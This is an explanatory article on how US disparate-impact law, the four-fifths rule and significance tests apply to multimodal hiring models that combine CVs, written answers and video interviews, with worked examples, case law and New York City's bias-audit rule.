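# The four-fifths rule and disparate-impact law applied to hiring models that combine CV, video and text

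## Hiring models that combine several signals, and the law on adverse impact

Many employers in the United States use software to score job applicants before anyone reads the application. Some of this software uses multimodal models, which combine several kinds of input, such as the fields of a CV, a written answer, and the picture and sound of a recorded interview. Federal discrimination law applies to hiring models as it does to paper tests or minimum height requirements, and the analysis usually starts by comparing selection rates. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the employer selects. The best-known comparison is the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from 1978. If one group's selection rate is less than 80 percent of the highest group's rate, federal agencies generally regard that as evidence of adverse impact, which is a substantially different selection rate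 that disadvantages a race, sex or ethnic group.

### From application to score

A woman applying for a customer-service job might upload a CV, write a short paragraph about herself and answer six questions on her laptop camera. Software can't combine these formats directly, so it first turns each item into features, which are lists of numbers.

Peña, Serna and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Centric Multimodal Machine Learning*, built an experimental recruitment model called FairCVtest on 24,000 synthetic profiles. The CV is the simplest input, with seven numbers between 0 and 1 for education, availability, experience, a recommendation letter and command of three languages. For the biography, the researchers replaced each word with a list of 300 numbers and used a small network to condense the sequence. They ran the photograph through ResNet-50, a standard image network, and reduced its 2,048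 output numbers to 20 to roughly match the size of the CV data. They had trained this network only to recognize faces, but its output still carries traces of gender and ethnicity, which a later model can use without being given either attribute.

The visual data in FairCVtest is a still photograph, while a recorded interview adds movement and sound. *PolyInterview* (2026) describes a platform that job-seekers use to practice interviews; employers do not use it for screening. One evaluator rates eye contact, facial expression, posture and gesture from the video, and another rates pronunciation, fluency and prosody (the rhythm and melody of speech). A language model can also score the transcript like any written answer. *E-AVI* (Wang, Che and colleagues, 2026) combines what the candidate says, how she sounds and how she looks, and extracts time-stamped evidence from the recording so that a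 reader can check the basis for the score.

The model's final output is a number, which in FairCVtest lies between 0 and 1. The researchers ranked 4,800 profiles that they had kept out of training and selected the top 1,000. This amounts to a cutoff, a score above which an applicant goes forward.

Such a score estimates another value, for example a recruiter's rating or later job performance, and the score error is the difference between the two. Employers can rarely compute this error exactly, but Peña and colleagues could because they had generated the true values themselves, using a formula whose weights they set after consulting a recruitment expert.

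### Early, late and intermediate fusion

Fusion is the engineering term for combining modalities, which can happen at different points in the pipeline. In the formulas below, *v*₁ stands for the features of the CV, *v*₂ for those of the written text, *v*₃ for those of the interview, and *p* for the final score. The formulas simplify those in *Learn to Combine Modalities in Multimodal Deep Learning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2018).

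Early fusion joins the features of all modalities end to end and trains one model, *h*, on the whole list:

$$p = h([v_1, v_2, v_3])$$

Late fusion gives each modality its own model and combines only the finished scores. The combining rule *F* may be an average, a vote or a further trained model:

$$p = F(h_1(v_1), h_2(v_2), h_3(v_3))$$

In intermediate fusion, a separate network *f* for each modality works out an internal representation of its input, and a last network *g* makes the prediction from those representations:

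$$p = g([f_1(v_1), f_2(v_2), f_3(v_3)])$$

Liu and colleagues describe this last design but don't call it intermediate fusion, a term used in *MultiMed* (2024), a study of medical models. It is easy to confuse with early fusion, which can also start from features extracted by another network. The *Review of multimodal machine learning approaches in healthcare* (2024) distinguishes the two by whether training the final model also adjusts the networks that extract the features. It does in intermediate fusion but not in early fusion. The face branch of FairCVtest is early fusion by this standard, because the team had fixed the image network's weights before training the final model.

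The choice can decide whether an applicant passes. Suppose that late fusion gives our applicant 0.72 for her CV, 0.64 for her text and 0.35 for her interview, and that the cutoff is 0.60. A plain average gives her 0.57, which fails, but respective weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 raise her score to 0.62, which passes. Early fusion produces no separate interview score, because the single model may weigh the same hesitant answer differently depending on the CV beside it. Late fusion is poor at capturing such interactions, as Liu and colleagues note, because it combines finished scores rather than raw inputs. However, it copes more easily when a modality is missing, for instance when the camera fails.

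Both approaches are in use today. *Listening to the Unspoken* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that won a 2025 competition in automated interview assessment. The system compresses video, audio and text from six answers into one shared representation before it scores the candidate. *PolyInterview* is closer to late fusion. Separate evaluators rate each answer, and the overall score is the mean of two sub-scores.

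### How widely employers use them

Estimates of AI use in hiring vary widely between surveys. Hirevue's *2026 Global AI in Hiring Report* (2026), a survey of more than 3,100 hiring managers worldwide by a company that sells interview software, found that 77 percent of HR leaders use AI weekly or daily. SHRM, the main US association of human-resources professionals, found that 27 percent of organizations use AI specifically for recruiting. Part of the gap exists because the surveys count different things. An HR manager who drafts emails with a chatbot every week would count toward the first figure but perhaps not the second.

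The evidence on interviews is thinner. HR Tech Feed's *1 in 3 Companies Anticipate AI Running Their Entire Hiring Process* reports an August 2025 survey of 1,399 US workers who knew their company's hiring practices. About 57 percent of the companies used AI in hiring. Of those, 79 percent used it to review resumes and 34 percent, or about 19 percent of all companies surveyed, used it for interviews. Resume Genius reports a similar share, with 18 percent of hiring managers using AI-assisted video interviews. Both surveys come from businesses that sell resume services, and SHRM puts AI use across recruiting as a whole at 27 percent, so one in five is probably nearer the top of the plausible range for interviews than the middle.

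None of these percentages is a count of tools that analyze faces. HR Dive, describing what appears to be the same August 2025 survey, mentions tools that analyze a candidate's language, tools that assess tone and some that collect facial recognition data, and the interview figure combines them. Hirevue describes its AI Interviewer as working from voice, and *Towards Smarter Hiring* (2025) tested whether language models could assess HR interviews from the transcript alone. A product that reads only transcripts cannot respond to skin color or facial expression, but it can still inherit the speech recognizer's mistakes, and word choice also carries social information. So a finding about face analysis does not automatically apply to a text-only product, or the reverse.

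Employers also differ in how much they rely on the score. HR Dive reports that among companies that use AI in hiring, 35 percent reject candidates on the AI's recommendation at any stage, and another 39 percent do so only in the initial stages.

### Title VII and *Griggs v. Duke Power*

The governing statute is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Its central provision, *Unlawful employment practices* (1995), makes it unlawful for an employer to refuse to hire someone "because of" race, color, religion, sex or national origin. On its face, this rule concerns motive, and lawyers call a breach of it disparate treatment. For example, an employer who told a vendor to mark down a particular foreign accent would be committing disparate treatment.

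Disparate impact, the other theory of liability, can make a neutral practice unlawful because it burdens a protected group, without proof that anyone intended the burden. The Supreme Court adopted this theory in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The facts of the case, set out in the opinion on FindLaw, explain much about the law that followed.

Duke Power's generating plant in Draper, North Carolina, had 95 employees, 14 of them Black. Until July 1965 the company employed Black workers there only in the Labor Department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any of the four operating departments. On the day Title VII took effect, the company stopped openly barring Black workers from the other departments and began requiring new employees outside Labor to have a high school diploma and pass two aptitude tests. Existing employees without a diploma could later qualify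 to transfer out of Labor by passing two tests, one of general intelligence and one of mechanical comprehension. The pass marks were near the national median for high school graduates, so the tests alone would have failed about half of all graduates. According to the 1960 census, 34 percent of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12 percent of Black men.

The lower courts found no discriminatory purpose behind the requirements. The Supreme Court left that finding in place but still ruled for the workers. Chief Justice Burger wrote that Title VII covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", and that "the touchstone is business necessity". Duke Power could not show that the requirements were necessary. It had adopted them without studying whether they predicted performance, on a general belief that they would improve the work force.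 White employees without diplomas who were hired before the rule continued to do the work satisfactorily and win promotion.

The developers of a hiring model may never have given it an applicant's race or sex, and an employer may have bought it in good faith, for much the same reason Duke Power bought its tests. Under *Griggs*, neither fact is a defense if the model disproportionately excludes one group and measures nothing that the job requires.

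### The three steps of a disparate-impact case

Congress wrote disparate-impact liability into Title VII in 1991, at 42 U.S.C. § 2000e-2(k), in response to *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989). In that case, as the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel recounts in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the Supreme Court held that an employer need only produce some evidence of a business justification, and that the burden of persuading the judge stayed with the workers. Congress moved that burden to the employer.

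Under current law, the plaintiff in a disparate-impact case must first demonstrate that the employer uses "a particular employment practice" that causes a disparate impact on a protected ground. For a hiring model, the evidence is normally statistics on who passed the screen. The employer must then demonstrate that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity", typically with a validity study, which is evidence that the procedure measures or predicts performance in the job. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative, which is another practice that would serve the employer's purpose with less disparate impact.

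Under section 2000e-2(k), an employer whose screen shows no disparate impact does not have to prove business necessity. Business necessity is a defense to disparate-impact claims but does not excuse intentional discrimination. When Congress added this provision in 1991, it also ruled out one obvious way to fix a disparate impact by forbidding employers to adjust test scores, or use different cutoffs, on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin.

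### The Uniform Guidelines

Title VII sets no numerical threshold for when a difference in selection rates becomes a disparate impact. The number most employers use comes from the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, adopted the guidelines jointly with the Civil Service Commission, the Department of Labor and the Department of Justice in August 1978. According to the EEOC's adopting notice, two differing sets of federal guidelines were in force at the time, and the agencies wanted a single federal position.

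*Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)* (2016), part of the Code of Federal Regulations, covers tests and any other selection procedure that an employer uses as a basis for hiring, promotion or similar decisions, including scored video interviews. It does not cover recruiting practices, such as where an employer advertises. The Guidelines support the federal ban on discrimination by race, color, religion, sex and national origin, but they require selection figures only by sex and for Black, American Indian, Asian, Hispanic and white applicants. They do not cover age or disability, so an employer could follow them fully without noticing that its speech model gives lower scores to applicants who stammer, which may well break disability law.

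The Guidelines turn the logic of *Griggs* into a working rule. A procedure with an adverse impact on a race, sex or ethnic group counts as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it or satisfies a separate provision for unvalidated procedures. If a procedure has no adverse impact, the employer need not conduct a validity study. The Guidelines' authority is in dispute as of 2026. The Office of Legal Counsel calls them unconstitutional, and Burrows, a former EEOC chair, rejects the office's reasoning in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026).

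### Equal selection and equal accuracy

The first step of a disparate-impact case compares how many people from each group were selected, which doesn't measure whether the model picked the right people. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and the model advances 30 of each, so the selection rates are identical. If the model handles the women's recordings badly, it might pick the 30 strongest men but choose the 30 women almost at random. Many well-qualified women would then lose their places to less qualified women, and the selection rates would not show it.

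Combining modalities gives a model more ways to be less accurate for one group than for another. Liu and colleagues point out that the noise in a modality varies from person to person, so a sharp photograph supports a more confident estimate than a blurred one. If cameras, lighting or speech recognition work less well for one group, score errors will tend to be larger for that group, and the fusion method affects how much of the error reaches the final score. In *Exploring Fusion Techniques in Multimodal AI-Based Recruitment*, Swati, Roy and Ntoutsi (2024) found larger average errors with late fusion than with early fusion on the FairCVtest profiles. The central legal question for these models is whether disparate-impact law, which starts with selection rates, can address a difference in accuracy between groups, and if so, at which of its three steps.

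## The four-fifths rule and the significance tests used with it

A plaintiff in a disparate-impact case must first show that two selection rates differ by enough to matter. Two common measures are the four-fifths rule, which is based on the size of the gap, and significance tests, which are based on how easily chance could have produced it. They often give different results, especially when the number of applicants is very small or very large.

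### Selection rates and the impact ratio

A group's impact ratio, *r*, is its selection rate, *s*, divided by the rate of the group with the highest one:

$$r_g = \frac{s_g}{s_{\text{highest}}}$$

The EEOC's *Adoption of Questions and Answers To Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (1979), the federal agencies' official commentary on the Uniform Guidelines, gives an example of an employer that hires 60 percent of its white applicants, 51 percent of its Black applicants, 48 percent of its Hispanic applicants and 45 percent of its American Indian applicants. The impact ratios for the last three groups are 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, so only the American Indian ratio falls below four-fifths. The benchmark is whichever group has the highest rate, which need not be white applicants or men.

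The agencies compare men with women and racial groups with one another, but they do not require comparisons for combined groups such as Black women. They reasoned that a procedure with no adverse impact by race or by sex is unlikely to have it on a combination of the two, but it can. Suppose that 100 people from each of four groups apply, and a model selects 50 white men, 60 white women, 60 Black men and 40 Black women. The selection rate is 50 percent for women and 55 percent for men, and 50 percent for Black applicants and 55 percent for white applicants. Both ratios are 0.91, above the four-fifths threshold, yet Black women are selected at only two-thirds the rate of white women or Black men. The agencies add in their commentary that the apparent exclusion of a subgroup may suggest discrimination.

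### Section 4D and its exceptions

The EEOC (1978) and the other agencies set out the four-fifths rule in section 4D of the Guidelines. They generally do not regard a ratio above four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, but they make exceptions for ratios both above and below that threshold.

A smaller gap can still be adverse impact if it is "significant in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer's actions have disproportionately discouraged one group from applying. A larger gap may not be adverse impact if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant, or if special recruiting has made the minority or female applicants atypical. *What Happened in Hazelwood* (1984), an American Bar Foundation article on statistics in discrimination cases, describes such recruiting by the police department in Washington, D.C., which urged Black residents to take its qualification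 test even if they doubted that they would pass. The Black pass rate fell as a result, and the Supreme Court did not treat the resulting gap as evidence of intent to discriminate.

When an employer's own numbers are too small to be reliable, section 4D lets the agencies consider a longer period, or results from the same procedure in similar circumstances elsewhere. Results from elsewhere could matter for purchased software, because a vendor's other customers may have thousands of results for the same model. If an employer keeps no records and employs fewer members of a group than would be expected from the labor market, the agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing data.

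The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) cited the 1978 Guidelines and discussed how existing requirements may apply to AI selection tools. The agency did not write a new numerical test for AI. It has since proposed rescinding the Guidelines, but the Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) predicts that statistical evidence will remain central in employment lawsuits even if they are rescinded.

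### Testing whether chance explains the gap

A common significance test for selection rates is the pooled two-proportion z-test. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, applied it to 4.2 million real applications that went through pymetrics, a vendor that scores applicants on how they play online games. For two groups with selection rates *s*₁ and *s*₂ and with *n*₁ and *n*₂ applicants, the test first works out the selection rate for everyone together:

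$$\hat{p} = \frac{s_1 n_1 + s_2 n_2}{n_1 + n_2}$$

It then divides the gap between the groups by its standard error, which is the typical size of the gap that chance would produce if both groups really shared that pooled rate:

$$z = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})\left(\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

If the two groups had the same underlying rate, *z* would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 about 5 percent of the time. By convention, researchers call a result beyond either value statistically significant.

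That 5 percent is not the probability that the employer is innocent. *What Happened in Hazelwood* illustrates this with a smudged fingerprint whose features occur in one person in 10,000. In a city of a million people, about 100 would match, so without other evidence the chance that a particular one of them is guilty is 1 in 100, not 9,999 in 10,000.

Courts usually measure disparities in standard deviations, a practice that comes from *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977). That U.S. Supreme Court case concerned grand jury selection in a Texas county where 79.1 percent of the population was Mexican-American. Over 11 years the county had summoned 870 people. Random selection would have produced about 688 Mexican-Americans, with a standard deviation of about 12. The actual number was 339, about 29 standard deviations lower. The Court said in a footnote that, in samples this large, a social scientist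 would begin to doubt random selection once the difference exceeded "two or three standard deviations".

The U.S. Supreme Court brought this measure into employment law three months later, in *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977). The school district, in the suburbs of St. Louis, had hired 405 teachers over two years, 15 of them Black. If the relevant labor market included the city, 15.4 percent of qualified teachers were Black, so the expected number of Black hires was about 62 and the shortfall was more than six standard deviations. If it excluded the city, 5.7 percent were Black, the expected number was about 23, and the shortfall was less than two standard deviations. The Court sent the case back for the trial judge to determine the right labor market, and said it did not mean to require precise calculations of significance.

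Both cases concerned purposeful discrimination and compared a group's share of those chosen with its share of an outside population. An employer that screens with software normally has records of who applied, so it can compare the groups' selection rates directly. The z-test above makes this comparison and also gives its result in standard deviations.

### Three worked cases

The table below applies both tests to three imaginary employers. In each case the better-placed group has a selection rate of 50 percent.

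| Case | Higher-rate group | Lower-rate group | Impact ratio | *z* | Threshold crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 38 of 100 (38%) | 0.76 | 1.97 | Both |
| (b) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 3 of 10 (30%) | 0.60 | 1.04 | Four-fifths only |
| (c) | 5,000 of 10,000 (50%) | 4,800 of 10,000 (48%) | 0.96 | 2.83 | Significance only |

In case (a), the employer selects 138 of 300 applicants, a pooled rate of 0.46. The standard error is the square root of 0.46 × 0.54 × (1/200 + 1/100), or about 0.061. Dividing the gap of 0.12 by the standard error gives a *z* of 1.97, which is above 1.96 but just below two standard deviations. *What Happened in Hazelwood* uses a slightly more cautious version of the test, with a "continuity correction" to allow for people coming in whole numbers. This lowers *z* to 1.84, which is not significant. Even case (a), which crosses both thresholds, therefore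 does so partly because of the choice of formula.

Case (b) has the widest gap of the three and the weakest evidence. If the employer had chosen one more person from the second group and one fewer from the first, the rates would be 45 and 40 percent and the impact ratio would rise to 0.89. The EEOC commentary gives a similar example, in which an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants. The ratio is 0.75, but if the employer had hired one more Black applicant and one fewer white applicant, the Black rate would have been higher. The agencies say they generally should not demand a validity study or take enforcement action on such numbers.

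Both tests are unreliable with groups as small as those in case (b). If the model's true selection rate is 50 percent for both groups, and one group has 20 applicants and the other 10, chance alone would push the lower group's impact ratio below 0.8 slightly more than half the time. If the true rates are instead 50 and 30 percent, the z-test would give a significant result only about one time in six. *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule*, an early study in a management journal, found that the four-fifths rule could produce large errors, both false alarms and missed disparities.

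Even with many applicants, a gap in selection rates can fail the four-fifths rule without being statistically significant if the employer selects very few of them. *What Happened in Hazelwood* cites figures from a 1981 case against PPG Industries, which had hired 86 of 2,499 white applicants and 24 of 1,050 Black applicants for utility crew jobs. The impact ratio was 0.66, but the gap was not statistically significant.

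Case (c) is the reverse, and high-volume screening makes it common. The impact ratio depends only on the two selection rates, while *z* also grows with the square root of the number of applicants. With selection rates of 50 and 48 percent and groups of equal size, *z* is 0.28 for 100 applicants per group and 0.89 for 1,000. It reaches 1.96 at about 4,800 per group.

The positions that Bommasani and colleagues studied drew an average of 2,404 applications each, and software can score that many at little extra cost. If those applicants were split evenly between two groups, a gap between selection rates of 50 and 46 percent would be statistically significant, even though the impact ratio would be 0.92. Across all positions together, the pymetrics models recommended 58.3 percent of white applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants. The impact ratio was 0.90, but *z* is above 30 for groups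 that large.

It is unclear whether case (c) would count as adverse impact under section 4D, which also requires practical significance but does not define it. The second group would need 200 more selections among its 10,000 applicants to match the first group's selection rate. That is a small difference in each applicant's chance of selection, about two percentage points, but it affects 200 people.

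### Selections or rejections

The impact ratio also depends on whether one counts the people who pass or the people who fail. If a model selects 80 percent of one group and 70 percent of another, the ratio of selection rates is 0.875, which passes the four-fifths rule. The same model rejects 20 percent of the first group and 30 percent of the second, and dividing the smaller rate by the larger gives 0.67, which would fail. The difference between the groups is 10 percentage points whichever outcome is counted, and *z* has the same magnitude. In case (a), the selection ratio of 0.76 fails, but the rejection rates are 50 and 62 percent, and their ratio of 0.81 would pass.

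The Guidelines compare selection rates, which makes the rule strict when few applicants pass a screen and lenient when most do. If the highest selection rate is 5 percent, a second group fails the rule when its rate is below 4 percent, a gap of just over one percentage point. If the highest rate is 95 percent, the second group's rate has to fall below 76 percent, at which point the screen rejects applicants from that group almost five times as often.

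The EEOC commentary illustrates this problem with a hypothetical rule against arrest records that disqualifies 10 percent of Hispanic applicants nationwide and 4 percent of other white applicants. The selection rates are 90 and 96 percent, so the impact ratio is about 0.94. The agencies would still find adverse impact, because the national sample is large and the rule disqualifies Hispanic applicants two and a half times as often. Case (c) has nearly the same impact ratio, 0.96, but the second group's rejection rate is only 1.04 times the first's. By this reasoning, the argument for practical significance is much weaker in case (c).

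Judges have not been consistent about such gaps. *What Happened in Hazelwood* gives the figures for two cases. In *Green v. Missouri Pacific Railroad* (1975), the employer had rejected 5.3 percent of Black applicants and 2.3 percent of white applicants because of past convictions, and the court found adverse impact. In *Moore v. Southwestern Bell* (1979), 10.5 percent of Black clerks and 3.4 percent of white clerks failed a promotion test. The difference was almost four standard errors, but the trial court did not consider it substantial, and the appeals court agreed. The gap in *Moore* was larger than the gap in *Green*, whether measured by selections or rejections.

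### Where 80 percent came from, and how courts treat it

According to *What Happened in Hazelwood*, whose informants included the head of the Justice Department's employment section, the federal four-fifths rule grew out of a California regulation. California officials could declare adverse impact only if a group's selection rate was below four-fifths of the highest group's rate and the difference was statistically significant. Compliance officers had trouble running significance tests correctly in the field, so the state came to rely on the tests much less. The federal agencies then adopted a version that kept a role for significance but was easier to administer. The same informants said that nobody had ever proposed using the four-fifths ratio alone as proof in court.

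This history left two readings of the rule. Bommasani and colleagues count adverse impact only when the ratio is below 0.8 and *z* is at least 1.96, and *What Happened in Hazelwood* also reads the rule as requiring both. But the agencies wrote in their 1979 commentary that a significance test is usually unnecessary unless an employer makes large numbers of selections. *What Happened in Hazelwood* calls that commentary "confusing to the point of incoherence". Of the three worked cases, only case (a) qualifies if a finding requires both tests, while all three qualify if either test is enough.

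Some scholars wanted to drop the ratio altogether. Elaine Shoben argued in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1978 that a significance test could replace the four-fifths rule and eliminate its flaws. *What Happened in Hazelwood* replies that significance tests assume something like random draws, and that real applicants are not a random sample of anyone. They differ in how they heard about the job and why they applied, and a larger sample does not remove such differences. In 1936, for example, the *Literary Digest* collected 2.4 million replies to a presidential poll and still predicted that Roosevelt would lose, but he won with 62 percent of the vote. The article also warns that a large employer would almost certainly fail a pure significance test over a trivial gap, as in case (c).

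This objection is strong when the question is why two groups differ, but weaker when the question is only whether a particular model passed one group less often, because the employer's records show that directly. Requiring practical significance would also screen out trivial gaps without setting the threshold at 0.8 for every job.

Failing the four-fifths rule is neither necessary nor sufficient for liability. A plaintiff can rely on a statistically significant gap even if the impact ratio is above 0.8, and an employer whose ratio is below 0.8 can still win with a validity study. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) report in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* that courts give more weight to significance tests, but judges do not apply those mechanically either. In a 1980 case against a sheet metal workers' union, 14 of 44 Black applicants and 41 of 80 others had entered a training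 program. The impact ratio was 0.62, and the gap narrowly missed the usual significance threshold. The judge considered the other evidence, decided that meeting such an exact standard was not essential, and found that the plaintiffs had made their initial case.

### From a rule of thumb to a definition of fairness

The main complaint of Watkins and colleagues is about computer science. They trace the problem to a 2015 paper by Feldman and colleagues, *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact*, which defined a data set as having disparate impact if

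$$\frac{\Pr(\text{yes} \mid \text{minority})}{\Pr(\text{yes} \mid \text{majority})} \leq 0.8$$

This formula resembles section 4D, but it defines disparate impact as a low ratio, while the agencies treat a low ratio as evidence, which an employer can answer. The formula also applies to any yes-or-no decision, not just employment decisions. It reduces several racial groups to two and uses the majority group for comparison instead of the group with the highest rate.

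That last change can reverse a result. Suppose white applicants are the majority and have a selection rate of 50 percent, while the rates for Asian and Black applicants are 60 and 45 percent. Under the Guidelines, the impact ratio for Black applicants is 45/60, or 0.75, which is below the four-fifths threshold. Measured against the white majority, it is 45/50, or 0.90, which is above it. A ratio of exactly 0.80 also counts as adverse impact under the formula, but it did not in the agencies' own example, where Hispanic applicants had that ratio.

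Software then spread the formula widely. Watkins and colleagues examined seven fairness toolkits, programs that developers use to check models for bias, and found that six suggested an 80 percent threshold. One of them, Aequitas, also applied the threshold to error rates, although the Guidelines contain no such rule. In the documentation for its own toolkit, pymetrics called the four-fifths ratio "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC". The seventh toolkit, Microsoft's Fairlearn, suggested no threshold and did not use the legal term.

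The critique is right about the definition. Ogletree Deakins, an employment law firm, similarly describes adverse-impact analysis as a statistical method, not a theory of liability. But Watkins and colleagues go too far when they call the ratio irrelevant to a court's finding. In a 1979 case over a fire captain examination, the judge considered the 80 percent rule. The examination had been passed by 417 of 562 white candidates and 5 of 12 Black candidates, and the small number of Black candidates affected how much weight he gave the rule.

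There is also a good case for the rule as a first screen. An employer can calculate the ratio in a minute without a statistician. The agencies also argue in its defense that a significance test will often miss a large and real difference when few people are selected. Their commentary describes the rule as a basis for an initial inference and for requests for more information, not as a safe harbor, and denies that the Guidelines tolerate "up to 20% discrimination". A toolkit that checks only the ratio would pass case (c), which has a ratio of 0.96 but a *z* of 2.83.

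## Turning model scores into selection rates, job by job

The worked cases above started from counts of people selected, but a model that combines a CV, a written answer and an interview gives each applicant only a score. Someone has to decide which scores count as selection. An employer might advance everyone above a cutoff, invite the 100 highest scorers, sort applicants into bands, or show the scores to a recruiter who chooses. The same scores can give an impact ratio above or below 0.8, depending on which of these outcomes an auditor counts as selection.

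### One model, several impact ratios

Suppose that a model's scores follow a bell-shaped normal distribution in each of two groups, with the same spread, and that one group's average is 0.2 standard deviations below the other's. This is a small gap. If one person came at random from each group, the person from the lower-scoring group would have the higher score about 44 percent of the time. For a cutoff *c* standard deviations above the higher-scoring group's average, and a gap of *d* standard deviations, the impact ratio is

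$$r = \frac{1-\Phi(c+d)}{1-\Phi(c)}$$

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. An employer that selects half of the higher-scoring group has set *c* at 0, and it selects 1 − Φ(0.2), or 42.1 percent, of the other group. The ratio is 0.84. To select only a tenth of the higher-scoring group, the employer has to raise *c* to 1.28. It then selects 1 − Φ(1.48), or 6.9 percent, of the other group, and the ratio is 0.69.

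| Higher-scoring group selected | Lower-scoring group selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 86.0% | 0.96 |
| 75% | 68.2% | 0.91 |
| 50% | 42.1% | 0.84 |
| 25% | 19.1% | 0.76 |
| 10% | 6.9% | 0.69 |
| 1% | 0.6% | 0.58 |

The model is the same in every row, but the ratio drops below four-fifths once the employer selects less than about 36 percent of the higher-scoring group. A normal curve thins out faster farther from its center, so the same gap removes a larger proportion of the people above a high cutoff. The stricter cutoff also weakens the statistical evidence of a difference, even though the ratio is worse. With 1,000 applicants in each group, *z* is about 3.6 when the employer selects half of the higher-scoring group and 2.5 when it selects a tenth.

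An employer that takes the top *k* applicants has no fixed cutoff, because the score an applicant needs depends on who else applied. Suppose an employer always invites the top 100, and the two groups above are equally large. Out of 200 applicants, it would invite about 54 from the higher-scoring group and 46 from the other, a ratio of 0.85. Out of 2,000, it would invite about 60 and 40, a ratio of roughly two-thirds. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, companies now receive nearly three times as many applications for entry-level jobs as in 2022. An employer that kept the same model and the same number of interview slots over that period may have started failing the four-fifths rule.

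Dividing scores into bands raises a similar problem. Pymetrics, the game-based vendor from the previous section, scored applicants between 0 and 1, and in its published results it counted every score above 0.5 as a recommendation. Bommasani and colleagues report that some clients preferred to split recommended applicants into "recommend" and "highly recommend", sometimes with traffic-light colors, and that others used five tiers. If the two recommended bands together contain half of the higher-scoring group, the 0.2 gap above gives a ratio of 0.84. If recruiters contact only applicants in the top band, and that band contains a fifth of the higher-scoring group, the ratio that matters to applicants is 0.74.

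When a recruiter sees the score and then decides, the model's recommendations have one selection rate and the recruiter's choices have another, and the two can differ a good deal. Bommasani and colleagues cite earlier research in which recruiters with few applications to read shortlisted applicants from the bottom half of the ranking 18 to 31 percent of the time. When a position attracts thousands of applications, a low score is much closer to a rejection, and the researchers treat it as one. An auditor with both sets of records should report both rates, because the recruiter can narrow or widen the gap between groups in the model's recommendations.

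### Cutoffs and ranking in the Uniform Guidelines

Under section 5G of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's Uniform Guidelines, if an employer uses a selection procedure in a way that has a greater adverse impact than another way of using it, the employer's evidence has to support that particular use. Evidence good enough for a pass-fail screen may not be good enough for ranking. To rank applicants fairly, the employer needs some reason to think that an applicant who scores 0.9 will do the job better than one who scores 0.8, whereas for a pass-fail screen it needs only a meaningful difference between applicants above and below the cutoff.

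Under Section 5H, a cutoff score should normally be "reasonable and consistent with normal expectations of acceptable proficiency within the work force". An employer may set a higher cutoff if it ranks applicants on a properly validated procedure and those scoring below that cutoff would have little or no chance of a job, but it should still consider the degree of adverse impact. An employer that relies on a study of whether scores predict performance should document how it determined normal proficiency and how it set the cutoff. If it weights different parts of the procedure, it should report those weights and the validity of the weighted total. For a late-fusion model, that would include the weights on the CV, text and interview scores.

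A vendor's default cutoff may have little to do with proficiency. Pymetrics trained each model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random profiles in its database. A score of 0.5 therefore means that an applicant's game play resembles the employees' and the random profiles' equally, and many people who score lower might do the job acceptably. Duke Power's pass marks, which were near the national median for high school graduates, had the same weakness.

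With the 0.2 gap above, an employer that advances half of the higher-scoring group passes the four-fifths rule and would usually not need a validity study. If it uses the same scores to rank applicants and take the top tenth, it fails the rule and would need evidence that supports ranking. The proposal to rescind the Guidelines has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, so these provisions may not last.

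### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Its *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), which took effect in July 2023, bars employers from using an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) gives the detailed method.

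For a tool that selects applicants or sorts them into classes, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios as under the Guidelines. For a tool that only produces scores, the rule instead uses a "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. The auditor then divides each group's scoring rate by the highest group's rate. An earlier draft of the rule compared average scores, but the department dropped that method after public comments.

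The rule requires three sets of comparisons: by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by the two combined. The combined comparison goes further than the federal agencies' 1979 commentary and would catch the previous section's model, which disadvantages Black women but passes both simpler tests. However, the combined results are hard to interpret when groups are small. In the rule's first worked example, a résumé screen with 2,571 applicants has an impact ratio of 0.98 for women, and no racial group falls below 0.84. The lowest combined ratio is 0.79, for Native American women, because the tool selected 7 of 17. One more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. An auditor may leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2 percent of the data, as this one does, but must still publish its numbers and explain the omission.

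The rule's second example, a tool that scores 168 applicants for "culture fit", shows much larger gaps. Three-quarters of Hispanic men score above the median, compared with a quarter of Asian women, which gives Asian women an impact ratio of 0.33. The employer could use this tool without breaching Local Law 144, which requires employers to publish impact ratios but sets no minimum. Title VII and other discrimination laws would still apply, and the published figures might help a plaintiff.

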